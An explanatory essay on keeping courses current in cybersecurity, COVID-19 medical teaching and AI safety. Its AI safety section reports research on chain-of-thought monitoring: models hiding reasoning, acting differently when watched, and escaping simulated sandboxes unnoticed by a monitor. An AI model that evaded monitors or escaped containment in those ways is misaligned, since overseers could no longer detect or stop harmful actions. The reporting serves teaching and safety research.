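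Carnegie Mellon is keeping picoCTF's global scoreboard but giving it less weight. It is developing tasks that require students to explain their method and its limits, and contests that teachers run in their own classrooms. It also plans badges for progress through a sequence of topics, but these look less promising because an AI agent that can solve one challenge can often solve the next. Kearns and colleagues also point to researchers who favour attack-defence contests because live opponents make them harder to automate. That advantage may not last. Anthropic reports that Claude came 10th of 28 teams in a live defence contest in 2025, although the attackers went easier on it than on the human teams.

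A course has an advantage over an open contest here because the lecturer knows the students. The lecturer can keep challenges as practice, where students who use AI to skip the work mostly harm themselves, and base the grade on a supervised exam or a conversation about the student's solution. That would be a big change for a course like Arizona State's, where challenges made up 80% of the grade, and talking to 300 students individually takes far longer than checking flags.

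Some teachers have made AI agents the subject of the exercise. The university contest iCTF added challenges about agents in March 2026, according to the ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026). *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* describes a class activity in which students consider whether to authorise "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do. The software is new, but students still have to ask how much access the job needs, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

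## Teaching from preprints during COVID-19

Cybersecurity lecturers who haven't kept up with the latest attacks can still teach old ones, because programmers keep making the same mistakes. Medical teachers had much less existing material to use in early 2020, when their students needed to learn about a newly discovered disease. Much of the new research came out as preprints, which no journal had yet checked. At some medical schools, students wrote the courses themselves. Trainee scientists reviewed preprints in public, and a few lecturers turned preprints into exercises. These efforts produced useful material very quickly, but there is little evidence about how much anyone learned from it.

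### Too many papers and too few teachers

Scientists published more than 125,000 articles on COVID-19 within ten months of the first confirmed case, including more than 30,000 preprints, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*. Many went to medRxiv, a preprint server for the health sciences that had opened in June 2019. *COVID-19 pre-peer review articles* (2021), an evidence summary by the COVID-19 Critical Intelligence Unit for the health service of New South Wales, Australia, reports that monthly submissions to medRxiv rose from 176 in July 2019 to 1,866 in June 2020. Scheifele and colleagues note that about two thirds of the preprints posted on medRxiv in 2020 were on COVID-19.

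medRxiv screens submissions but doesn't review them. The screening covers offensive or unscientific content and material that might endanger people's health, according to Anderson and Ledford (2021), in *Who’s Guarding the Gate?*. It took four to five days, compared with about 60 days for the faster peer review that many journals introduced during the pandemic (Ide, Koshiba and colleagues (2021), in *Guidelines Are Urgently Needed for the Use of Preprints*). A trial with the wrong statistical test could easily get through.

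Early preprints and peer-reviewed papers differed on basic facts, such as how many people each patient infects. The New South Wales summary describes a comparison of estimates made by 1 February 2020, in which the preprints averaged 3.61 and the peer-reviewed papers 2.54. At the higher figure, one case would lead to about 610 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with 106 at the lower. The preprint average fell to 3.02 when the researchers left out two outliers, and the confidence intervals overlapped even before that. Teaching a range from several papers would have been safer than teaching a single number.

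Teachers had little time to sort through all this. The University of Michigan's medical school suspended students' clinical placements on 17 March 2020 and had no other course ready for them. The faculty who would normally have written one were back treating patients (Kercheval, Khamees and colleagues, *Coping with COVID-19*, 2021).

### Courses that students wrote

Harvard Medical School closed its classrooms in mid-March 2020. About 30 students then spent 72 hours drafting a course on COVID-19 and released it on 20 March, according to Scientific American's *How to Think about COVID-19 like an M.D*. The course began as a shared online document and soon moved to a free website. According to Harvard Medical School's *A COVID-19 Curriculum*, the students reviewed one another's material before sending it to faculty experts, many of whom were dealing with the disease directly. The students updated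 the site every week, and a month after the launch about 60 of them were working on it.

The course eventually had eight modules. *Learning During and From a Crisis* (2021) reports that it had reached nearly 80,000 users in 132 countries, was available in 28 languages, and had been referred to or built into courses by more than 30 other American medical schools. These figures show strong demand from students but don't measure how much anyone learned, since a visitor who glanced at one page also counts as a user.

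The design made the course fairly easy to keep current. Each module stands alone, so new advice on treatment didn't affect the module on medical ethics. For the latest statistics, the modules point to sources that other people maintain. Several modules cover subjects that change slowly, such as the principles of epidemiology and how to break bad news. In one exercise, students draft a reply to someone on Facebook who asks why COVID-19 has caused so much more disruption than swine flu. A lecturer could set the same question a year later and expect a better-informed answer.

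Wolfram Goessling, the students' faculty mentor, said that the knowledge gap between teachers and learners was almost nonexistent. That was probably true of COVID-19 itself, but the professors knew far more about viruses and immunity in general and had read many more clinical trials, so they were better able to recognise an implausible claim. Students can write the first draft of a course on a new subject, but they need experts to check it.

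The COVID-19 Medical Student Curriculum's *Curriculum Overview* says that the Harvard students no longer update the modules regularly because good resources for medical students are now widely available. Readers of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 mostly got no such notice. Student teams also tend to break up as their members graduate. Michael Kochis, one of the Harvard organisers, was about to graduate and start training as a surgeon when the course came out.

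Indiana University School of Medicine made a student-designed course compulsory for all 724 of its third- and fourth-year students in May 2020. The two-week course was entirely online. Students spent about two thirds of it working alone on recorded lectures, readings and discussion boards, and the rest in small groups and live sessions. Faculty experts reviewed all the material, and clinicians and other staff led the live sessions.

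Before and after the course, students rated their agreement with 17 statements about what they knew and could do, on a scale from 1 to 5. The results cover the 645 students (89%) who completed both surveys.

| Area | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.03 | 4.04 |
| Skills | 3.59 | 4.14 |
| Abilities | 3.03 | 4.05 |

These are large gains in confidence, but the researchers didn't test whether the students knew more. They acknowledge that students' own ratings are a poor measure of learning. McMaster's medical students, for example, had overlooked gaps in their own knowledge. The study also had no comparison group, because every eligible student had to take the course. Students almost certainly learned about COVID-19 elsewhere in May 2020, and some may have given generous ratings because their classmates had designed the course. They gave the course a moderate average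 rating of 3.70 out of 5 as an effective learning experience.

Michigan's students wrote a course on pandemics in general. Such a course can draw on earlier outbreaks, so it should stay useful for longer than one on COVID-19 alone. One student drafted an outline after asking classmates what they wanted to learn, fifteen volunteers wrote the content, and faculty experts checked it. At Harvard and Michigan, the faculty checked material instead of writing it, which presumably took much less of their time. Indiana's faculty also recorded lectures and helped set the course's aims.

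### Trainees as public reviewers

When much of their laboratory work stopped, immunologists at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York used the free time to start the Sinai Immunology Review Project, in which students and junior researchers reviewed COVID-19 preprints. Members first ranked the preprints on medRxiv and bioRxiv, the biology server, by relevance to immunology. Trainees then reviewed the most relevant ones in detail, and a faculty member checked each review. The project posted the approved reviews publicly next to the preprints and collected them on a website. *Nature Reviews Immunology* published summaries of particularly interesting preprints in a weekly column.

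At one count, the group had ranked 1,772 preprints and approved 118 reviews, or about one for every 15 preprints. The ranking made the work manageable, but it measured relevance, not quality, so readers couldn't conclude anything about how good a preprint was from its lack of a review.

Even 118 careful reviews gave readers much more than they would have had otherwise. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* found that only 7.3% of the 52,736 preprints from 2020 on the two servers had any comments, and that the median length in a sample of those comments was 43 words.

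The project's reviews had limits, according to *Sinai Immunology Review Project*, an entry in a directory run by ASAPbio, which promotes preprints in biology. Reviewers gave their names and covered the whole paper, but they didn't check the data or the computer code. The process also had no step for authors to reply, so if a trainee misunderstood a method, the faculty member had to notice.

A group at Oxford was doing similar work. In late 2020 the two groups set up a joint weekly online journal club, according to a University of Oxford announcement. Seventy people came to the first joint session, half from each institution, according to the organisers' project plan, published by ASAPbio. The audience voted online on the preprints so that junior members had as much say as senior ones. The club planned to choose two preprints a month for the journal's column. It also hoped to work with PREreview,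 which trains reviewers, because early-career scientists get few chances to review papers.

The idea of discussing preprints in journal clubs predates the pandemic. *Using Preprints for Journal Clubs*, an earlier editorial, looked at 112 papers chosen by clubs at four universities and found that 53% came from *Cell*, *Nature*, *Science* or their sister journals. Demanding reviewers have already removed many of the faults from such papers, so trainees who read nothing else get less practice at finding faults themselves.

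The joint club continued after the emergency. Karolinska Institutet (2022) reports that its researchers joined in November 2021 and that the club had broadened from COVID-19 to immunology in general. The group, now called Preprint Club, was still meeting every week in December 2025 (Preprint Club, 2025). The broader subject and the format probably both helped, since research groups hold journal clubs anyway, whereas the Harvard students had to find extra hours every week to keep a website current.

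In *The Preprint Club*, Richter, Gea-Mallorquí and colleagues (2023) present the club as an approach to peer review. It's less clear how well it works as training. The organisers planned to judge it by surveys, how much discussion the highlighted preprints attracted and how many people read the column. None of these would show whether members had become better reviewers. In research on teaching evidence-based medicine, journal clubs improved knowledge more consistently than skills, which gives some reason for caution.

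### Comparing a preprint with the published paper

Scheifele and colleagues designed an exercise in which students compare their criticisms of a paper with those of experts. Students first read a preprint and write down what is wrong with its results section. They then read the version a journal later published and list what changed. Most of the changes presumably came from reviewers' requests, so the list is a rough guide to what experts objected to. Finally, students reflect on the differences. They receive each worksheet only after handing in the previous one, and the class discusses every stage.

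The researchers tried the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with 27 biology students at three American institutions, using ten pairs of papers. The table gives the averages per student.

| Type of problem | Students' criticisms of the preprint | Changes students found in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| More experiments, repetition or controls needed | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| Statistical test needed | 0.08 | 0.09 |
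| Clarification needed | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Conclusion not supported by the data | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Total | 2.04 | 3.38 |

On average, only 0.08 of a student's criticisms matched a change in the published version, and only two students had anticipated any of the changes. The students readily pointed out unclear passages but were much worse at spotting conclusions that went too far. Only about one student in eight criticised a conclusion, although the published papers had about one changed conclusion each.

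This is discouraging for anyone who hopes students can judge new research by themselves. Most of these students were in their final year, and they missed nearly everything the scientists later fixed. However, a student's criticism may be right even if it matches none of the changes, because reviewers overlook problems too. The scientists may also have made some of the changes on their own initiative.

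The figures show where students start, but not how much the exercise helps them. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't ask students to criticise a second preprint afterwards, which would have been a simple test of improvement. In their written reflections, students reported learning about careful wording, the interpretation of data and the purpose of peer review. The sample was small, and perhaps slightly smaller than stated, since several of the averages are possible for 24 students but not for 27.

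The exercise is still attractive because the published paper gives the lecturer a ready-made answer key. It works in any subject where preprints go on to peer review. Scheifele and colleagues recommend using more than one pair of papers per class, because students' opinions of preprints seemed to depend on how much their own paper had changed. The main drawback is that the exercise can't use the newest research, because the lecturer has to wait for a published version. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found a median gap of 186 days between preprint and publication.

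Sometimes a student finds a problem that experts have missed. Jack Lawrence was a third-year biomedical science student when he reviewed a highly cited preprint for coursework (St George's, University of London, *St George's student uncovers false data in influential Covid-19 research papers*, 2021). The preprint covered the use of ivermectin, a drug for parasitic infections, to treat and prevent COVID-19. *The Rheumatologist* reports that Lawrence found deaths in the raw data that were missing from the paper, and deaths dated before the first patient enrolled. Further checks showed that about 80 patients appeared more than once, with the same initials and typing errors. Lawrence and *The Guardian* contacted the company that hosted the preprint, and it was gone the next day.

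Lawrence succeeded by looking at the raw data. The Sinai reviewers didn't do this, and many researchers don't share their data. One exceptional student's success doesn't show that coursework like this usually works. But some of the checks, such as comparing a date of death with the date the trial began, needed very little specialist knowledge.

### How well the preprints held up

A teacher considering assigning a preprint would like to know how often preprints turn out to be wrong. Anderson and Ledford followed 39 preprints posted on medRxiv between February and May 2020, all about hydroxychloroquine or remdesivir, two possible treatments that were constantly in the news. Journals later published five, and their authors withdrew two. The two withdrawn preprints reached significantly more people on social media than the others.

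Two withdrawn papers are too few to support a general rule, and Anderson and Ledford couldn't tell whether people had shared them approvingly or to criticise them. The five preprints that reached journals had more views and news coverage than those that stayed on the server, so good work got attention too. Anderson and Ledford's advice for teachers doesn't depend on the social media result. In June 2020, the research database PubMed began including COVID-19 preprints, so doctors could come across them in an ordinary search, and patients could bring them to an appointment. Students of evidence-based medicine therefore need practice with papers that nobody has reviewed.

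Other researchers who compared preprints from the first months of the pandemic with later versions of the same work found many changes. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* examined 139 studies that existed in more than one version. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24% of them, and in 21% the estimated effect changed by at least a tenth or the result gained or lost statistical significance. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) compared 184 preprints with the published articles. They found major changes to the conclusions in 17.2% of COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of others, although only one article contradicted its preprint.

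Later studies of randomised trials were more reassuring. Bai and colleagues found 152 preprints of COVID-19 trials from 2021, and journals had published 119 of them by October 2022. The published version differed from the preprint in 65 cases (55%), for example in its analysis or secondary outcomes, but the main conclusion changed in only two. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) compared the two versions of 109 trials of COVID-19 drugs and found no changed conclusions. In 81 of the trials, every outcome the researchers checked was consistent.

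The findings differ partly because the earlier studies covered other kinds of research, from the most hurried months of the pandemic. The researchers also defined a changed conclusion differently. Bai and colleagues counted only switches between finding a treatment beneficial and finding it not beneficial, while Brierley and colleagues also counted smaller shifts. Davidson and colleagues left out 13 trials in which large changes were more likely because the preprint reported interim results and the journal article reported final ones.

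Most of these comparisons also leave out preprints that never reached a journal, which are probably worse. AJMC's *Most COVID-19 RCT Abstracts Posted to medRxiv Published After 1 Year* (2023) describes a study in which one in five trial preprints were still unpublished after a year. Those preprints were less complete and put a more favourable spin on their results. Bai and colleagues found that journals published trials with a low risk of bias at about three times the rate of those with a high risk.

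Agreement between a preprint and its published version also shows only that peer review changed little. If a preprint contained false data and a journal published it word for word, these studies would count the two versions as consistent. Even so, a lecturer could reasonably have taught from the preprint of a large, carefully run trial without waiting for the journal, while a small observational study from spring 2020 needed much more caution.

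### Why withdrawals are a poor measure

The number of withdrawn preprints might seem like a simpler measure of reliability. The New South Wales summary reports that 18 preprints had been withdrawn from medRxiv by the end of June 2020, and gives this as 0.002% of the total. But medRxiv had posted 7,695 preprints by then, so the correct calculation is

18 ÷ 7,695 = 0.0023 = 0.23%

The printed percentage is about a hundred times too low, apparently because someone added a percent sign to the proportion without multiplying by 100. Most of the text in the summary's tables comes directly from other publications, so the mistake may have come from one of them.

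A later count supports the corrected figure. Ross, Sever and colleagues, in *medRxiv Preprint Submissions, Posts, and Key Metrics, 2019-2021*, report 47 withdrawals among 27,674 preprints, or 0.17%. The withdrawal rate was similar for preprints on COVID-19 (30 of 16,465, or 0.18%) and preprints on other subjects (17 of 11,209, or 0.15%).

These withdrawal rates are far lower than the share of preprints whose conclusions changed. Authors usually decide for themselves whether to withdraw a paper, and many mistakes are corrected in a revised version or never corrected. A low withdrawal rate is therefore weak evidence that preprints were sound.

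Teachers can also miss a withdrawal. Ide and colleagues found that two preprints on ivermectin had vanished from one server without explanation. medRxiv kept the withdrawn papers and put a notice on the web page, but not on the PDFs of earlier versions, so a lecturer with a saved copy would have seen no sign of the withdrawal. A report by Imperial College London that received heavy media coverage had cited one of the withdrawn preprints, whose promised replacement had still not appeared more than eight months later. Lecturers who assign a preprint should record which version they used and check its web page again before class.

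### Surgisphere and the limits of peer review

Teachers who waited for peer review could still have taught a serious mistake. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that claimed to have records from 671 hospitals. Within days, WHO paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers then noticed implausible figures, including more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Surgisphere would not give independent reviewers its full data, and on 4 June three of the study's four authors retracted it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another study based on Surgisphere data the same day.

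Peer reviewers usually see a paper without its raw data, so even careful reviewers can miss unreliable records. *The Lancet* later changed how it reviews studies that use large datasets of this kind. But in May, a lecturer who had told students to trust only reviewed papers would have had no reason to doubt this one.

Some of the best evidence of that summer came out as a preprint. A large British trial called RECOVERY found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients. The trial's statisticians spent a weekend looking for mistakes in the analysis before the researchers released the finding. Bai and colleagues note that doctors adopted the drug as standard treatment before a journal had published the full results. Peter Horby, one of the trial's leaders, later argued that delays from peer review could lead to deaths.

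Students would have judged these two studies better by asking how each had been done than by asking where it had appeared. RECOVERY assigned patients to treatments at random. The *Lancet* study was observational and relied on records that nobody outside the company could inspect. Study design isn't a complete safeguard, because the ivermectin preprint had also described a randomised trial. Students also need to ask whether anyone independent has seen the data.

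Retractions don't clearly show that journals were more reliable than preprint servers. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* found 46 retracted COVID-19 papers by 19 December 2020, of which 31 had appeared in journals and 15 on preprint servers. Preprints therefore made up about a third of the retractions, while estimates of their share of all COVID-19 papers that year ranged from 17% to 30%. However, the New South Wales summary cites a survey of the first three months in which 21% of journal papers on COVID-19 reported original research, compared with 90% of preprints. Papers without original research, such as commentaries, contain little data that could turn out to be false, so journals' retraction rate for original research may have been no lower than that of preprint servers.

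Researchers also kept citing high-profile COVID-19 papers after journals had retracted them, according to Monash University's *Retraction inaction*. A student could therefore come across a retracted finding in a newer paper, or in a lecturer's old slides, with no sign of the retraction.

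## How AI safety differs from medicine and cybersecurity

An accurate AI safety paper can still mislead students if companies have since replaced the models it describes. In contrast, a lecturer who taught from a faulty COVID-19 preprint was repeating an error in the paper itself. AI safety teachers also have fewer measured outcomes to rely on, less agreement about what students should know, and almost no institutions that check their courses.

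### Why findings expire

A statement in a lecture can go out of date because it was wrong from the start, because later research refined it, or because the thing it describes has changed. Medical teachers mostly deal with the first two. For example, guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent clots after a stroke, although the stockings did not prevent them. New trials can also refine the estimate of a drug's benefit without any change in the drug's effect.

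AI safety researchers make mistakes and refine their results too, but they also study systems that companies keep rebuilding. Research on monitoring shows how quickly this rebuilding can change what a course should teach.

Developers often use one AI model to watch another while it works. The monitor checks the other model's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works on a problem), or both, and can stop that model before it does harm. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gave developers a valuable chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They also warned that monitors would miss some misbehaviour and that this chance might be fragile.

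Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model needs to write it down and can't easily choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported encouraging evidence that frontier models had little control over what they wrote. By November, OpenAI researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that training models with rewards, or on text from other models, could increase this control. It also found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could solve more problems without writing anything down. The researchers expected models to become harder to monitor as they became more intelligent.

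The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published its own measurements on 2 December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to Ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not need to write out its working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

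In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither figure shows how often the public version would escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

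If a lecturer had made a slide in March saying that AI models can't control what they write in their reasoning, it would have been misleading by December, even though nobody had found anything wrong with OpenAI's study. A slide saying that the models OpenAI tested in March had little control would still be true, but students would need a newer result beside it. Dropping the topic would be an overreaction, because AISI still considers monitoring useful.

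Carefully worded course aims can stay useful through this kind of change. *Week 5* of MIT AI Alignment's summer 2026 curriculum asks students to explain why monitoring a model's reasoning is a "promising but fragile" opportunity. That aim still works after AISI's report, which gives students much better evidence of the fragility.

A half-life of AI safety knowledge would be hard to define for the same reason. Poynard's specialists could decide whether a conclusion about hepatitis was still true. Asked the same about OpenAI's March result, they would have to answer yes for the old models and no for some of the new ones. The half-life would then depend largely on whether researchers had named the models in their conclusions. Some researchers do put the limit in the title, as in "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity", an optional reading in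 MIT AI Alignment's *Week 1*.

Medicine and cybersecurity partly resemble AI safety. Several antibody drugs for COVID-19 stopped working when new variants of the virus spread, even though the original trials had been sound. Attackers also change their methods when defenders block the old ones. But most of medicine deals with things that change more slowly, and a cybersecurity lecturer can keep an old program in a virtual machine and attack it for years. When a company withdraws an AI model, teachers may have no way to repeat an exercise that used it.

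Companies also decide how to build each new model. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitoring, and the November study identified some of the decisions that matter. A frontier lab could choose to keep its models easier to monitor, though this might make them somewhat less capable. Teachers therefore can't rely on technical trends alone to predict how long a finding will last.

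### Few outcomes to measure

Medical researchers can give aspirin to half the patients in a trial and count the heart attacks in each group. AI safety researchers can't do the equivalent for the harms that worry many of them most, such as people losing control of advanced AI or terrorists using it to cause a pandemic, because these have not happened.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose that every year since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had carried the same chance, p, of an AI catastrophe. The chance of getting through four years without one would be

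(1 − p)⁴

If the annual risk of a catastrophe is a constant p, the chance of four years without one is (1 − p)^4, which falls to 5% when p is about 53%. By the usual statistical standard, four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only annual risks above about 53%. The assumption of a constant risk is unrealistic, because the models have changed so much. A safeguard that cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.5% would be extremely valuable, but it could take centuries of records to see the difference.

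Researchers therefore measure other things that they argue are related to the harm. Wang and colleagues measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write, and called these "imperfect proxies" for how easy a model is to monitor. Even a perfect measure of that would not measure the harm itself, since a developer might ignore the monitor's alarm. Medical teachers have a similar problem when students' test scores rise after a course in evidence-based medicine and nobody knows whether patients benefit, but researchers could find out by following the patients.

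A model may also behave differently during a test. Ifeng Tech reports that AISI found models sometimes performed differently when they were being monitored. Medical researchers reduce similar problems by not telling patients which treatment they are getting, but AI testers have to disguise the whole test from a model that may be good at recognising one. MIT AI Alignment's *Week 6* asks students to explain why this "evaluation awareness" threatens the validity of tests.

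Few outsiders can check the results either. Most researchers couldn't repeat AISI's sandbox test because they can't get the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. The newest model AISI tested escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, a lower rate than Mythos 5.2's but higher than earlier models'. AISI gave only the model's code name, DERWENT, and did not disclose who made it. AISI doesn't sell the models, so its findings are more independent than a company's. But a teacher who reads them still has to trust AISI, as readers of the Surgisphere study had to trust the company that held the data.

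Some things in AI safety can still be measured. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points to recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, including one during AISI's own testing. Researchers can study such incidents much as security staff study break-ins. They can also test safeguards directly. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

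Evidence about misuse and small incidents is therefore closer to the evidence cybersecurity teachers use. Evidence about catastrophes depends much more on argument and on experiments whose relevance to the real danger is disputed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood. If AI safety students ranked studies as medical students do, they would have few randomised trials to put near the top, and none that measured the most serious outcome.

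### Disagreement about what belongs in a course

Most cybersecurity experts would agree that a graduate should understand access control and cryptography, even though they disagree about how to divide up their field. AI safety researchers disagree about which dangers matter most and what to do about them, and some of the policies they favour conflict, so a course could not recommend them all. When BlueDot interviewed more than 50 experts for its 2025 redesign, those most worried about bad actors tended to favour central government control over the training and use of AI, while those most worried about concentration of power preferred decentralised training and efforts to make society more resilient.

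University courses also differ in emphasis. *CS 690S* (2026), a graduate course at the University of Massachusetts, focuses on machine learning methods for making AI systems follow human values. It has no textbook or single definition of alignment. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a Canadian graduate course for 2026–27, spends one week on mathematical guarantees that a system will behave as specified and another on decision theory and models of agency. MIT AI Alignment has no week on either topic, but has one on law and policy, including liability and export controls.

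These courses have more in common than their titles suggest, which supports writing down a common core. The Canadian course, MIT AI Alignment and BlueDot all teach scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that are too hard for the supervisor to judge directly. All three include debate, where models argue with each other in front of a judge, and the use of weaker models to train stronger ones. A published core would help students notice when their course had left out something important, and it would help lecturers from other fields, who may not know where to start. Cybersecurity departments found several competing frameworks useful even though none was the single correct view.

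Student groups already have something like a common core, although nobody negotiated it. The researcher Ngo compiled and maintained an influential early reading list, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, and BlueDot's courses later became the usual model. Toronto's student group, TAISI, described its autumn 2025 alignment curriculum as "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. In *Governance Course*, a participant says the courses run by student groups at Harvard and MIT are also versions of BlueDot's. Four of the eight required readings in the first week of MIT's spring 2025 course also appear in BlueDot's 2023 *Unit 2*.

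These reading lists are similar partly because of choices made by one organisation and, before that, one person, so their similarity is weak evidence that experts agree on what matters. Supporters of a published core could argue that it would at least be clear who had chosen the topics and how others could object. For example, more than 200 people contributed to the American standards for teaching AI and cybersecurity together.

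The opposing argument is that a formal core would give one school's priorities more authority than the evidence supports. Someone would have to decide how to divide time between catastrophic risks and harms that are already common, and whether governance deserves as much attention as alignment. Once employers and funders began using the core, students would have good reason to learn its priorities and little reason to explore others. Surveying practitioners about their work, as cybersecurity certifying bodies do, wouldn't solve the problem. Frontier labs and a few nonprofits employ many of the practitioners, so the results would largely reflect the work those organisations have chosen to fund.

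Many courses, for example, include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Some researchers hope that it will reveal whether a model is deceiving people. But Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in a piece included in MIT AI Alignment's summer curriculum that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be only one defence among several. A core that required students to master interpretability techniques could lead them to think this dispute was settled.

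The objection is stronger against a core that ranks problems than against one that lists ideas and disputes. MIT AI Alignment asks students for the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability. In Princeton POLARIS Lab's *COS 598A*, students choose papers and debate questions such as how to stop someone misusing a model. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* is more selective, but its compiler warns that it reflects "my opinionated views of the field" and the topics that Redwood works on. Even a list of disputes would not be neutral, because someone must decide which ones to include.

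### Nobody to enforce standards

AI safety has no equivalent of a medical licence, and no accreditor checks how people teach it. The closest exception is the US National Security Agency, which recognises programmes in securing AI systems, but these cover only part of AI safety. A university may have to approve a new course, and ABET may inspect the computing degree that includes it, but neither is likely to notice that a lecture on monitoring is nine months old. Student groups and nonprofits can teach AI safety without anyone's approval.

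Employers and research fellowships have more influence. BlueDot Impact advertises its technical course as preparation for competitive fellowships such as MATS and Astra, and for jobs at frontier labs. If fellowship selectors started asking applicants about a new topic, courses would have a strong reason to teach it. But selectors want to find promising researchers and have no duty to check that what the other students learned is accurate.

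AI safety teachers do have some shared references. The International AI Safety Report is the closest to a medical review. Governments commissioned it after the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. They published an interim version in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026. They also issued two shorter "key updates" in October and November 2025 because a yearly report couldn't keep up with the field.

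Like a clinical guideline, the report has dated editions, and a named group of experts reads the research so that individual lecturers don't have to. But it covers the whole field, from what AI can do to how companies manage risks, so it can't search for and appraise every study on each question as a Cochrane review would. It also makes no policy recommendations, whereas a guideline panel tells doctors which treatment to use. Leaving recommendations out is probably sensible given how much the experts disagree, but it means teachers have no agreed answer to pass on.

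The International AI Safety Report is the field's main consensus document, but it is not yet the standard starting point for courses that a major guideline would be in medicine. In one version of its policy syllabus, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) began the week on risks with the interim report. Another version, apparently an earlier one, began that week with a 2023 overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Week 4 of MIT AI Alignment's 2026 curriculum requires the overview and lists the 2026 report in the lowest category of optional reading.

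AISI's own publications come closer to regular monitoring of the evidence. It intends to publish its Frontier AI Trends Report regularly. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews and a literature review to forecast how oversight might weaken, and AISI then tested part of that forecast in its December study. A lecturer could use the two to compare a prediction with later measurements. They come from one institute, though, and several people worked on both.

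The nearest equivalent to ATT&CK for threats to AI systems is MITRE's ATLAS, which uses the same structure of tactics and techniques. It also includes case studies that lecturers can use in class. ATLAS is useful for teaching how someone might corrupt a model's training data or trick it into revealing secrets. But its entries describe attacks, and a model that learns the wrong goal during training may cause harm without anyone attacking it. A course built around ATLAS would therefore miss much of alignment.

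The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI and groups reports of the same event together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news coverage. Lecturers can use both to find recent cases, but not to estimate how often something goes wrong. Journalists report unusual events more than routine ones, and a company may never disclose what happens inside its own systems. The databases also don't record how many times people used AI without trouble, so a rise in recorded incidents could mean only that more people were using it.

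Companies publish some cases themselves. OpenAI's alignment blog has a section for "Misalignment Reports and Notices". These reports can include details that no journalist would have, but the company decides what to investigate and how to describe it. A teacher could treat such a report like Grafana's account of its own break-in and ask students to look for gaps.

### How AI safety courses are updated now

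BlueDot carried out the most ambitious recent course revision. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff decided that their courses no longer covered enough. They read published work on AI safety strategy and asked their 50 or more experts how soon dangerous AI might arrive, how many resources it would take to control and how quickly its abilities would spread. They also asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting.

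The answers varied so much that BlueDot chose defence in depth, a framework with room for most of them. It calls for several independent safeguards in case one fails. BlueDot's version has five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models do, withstanding attacks and adapting society to advanced AI. BlueDot planned a two-hour introduction, four foundational courses and a set of advanced programmes, and started hiring specialists to design and run them.

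This was a reasonable way to handle disagreement, since the framework has room for both a student who cares about treaties and one who cares about interpretability. BlueDot acknowledges that people will still disagree fiercely about what counts as dangerous. It doesn't explain how it chose its experts, who came from the AI safety community and may have shared assumptions that outsiders would question. The revision was also slow compared with the field. BlueDot expected to launch the new courses in late 2025, about a year after o3, and to complete the set over the following year.

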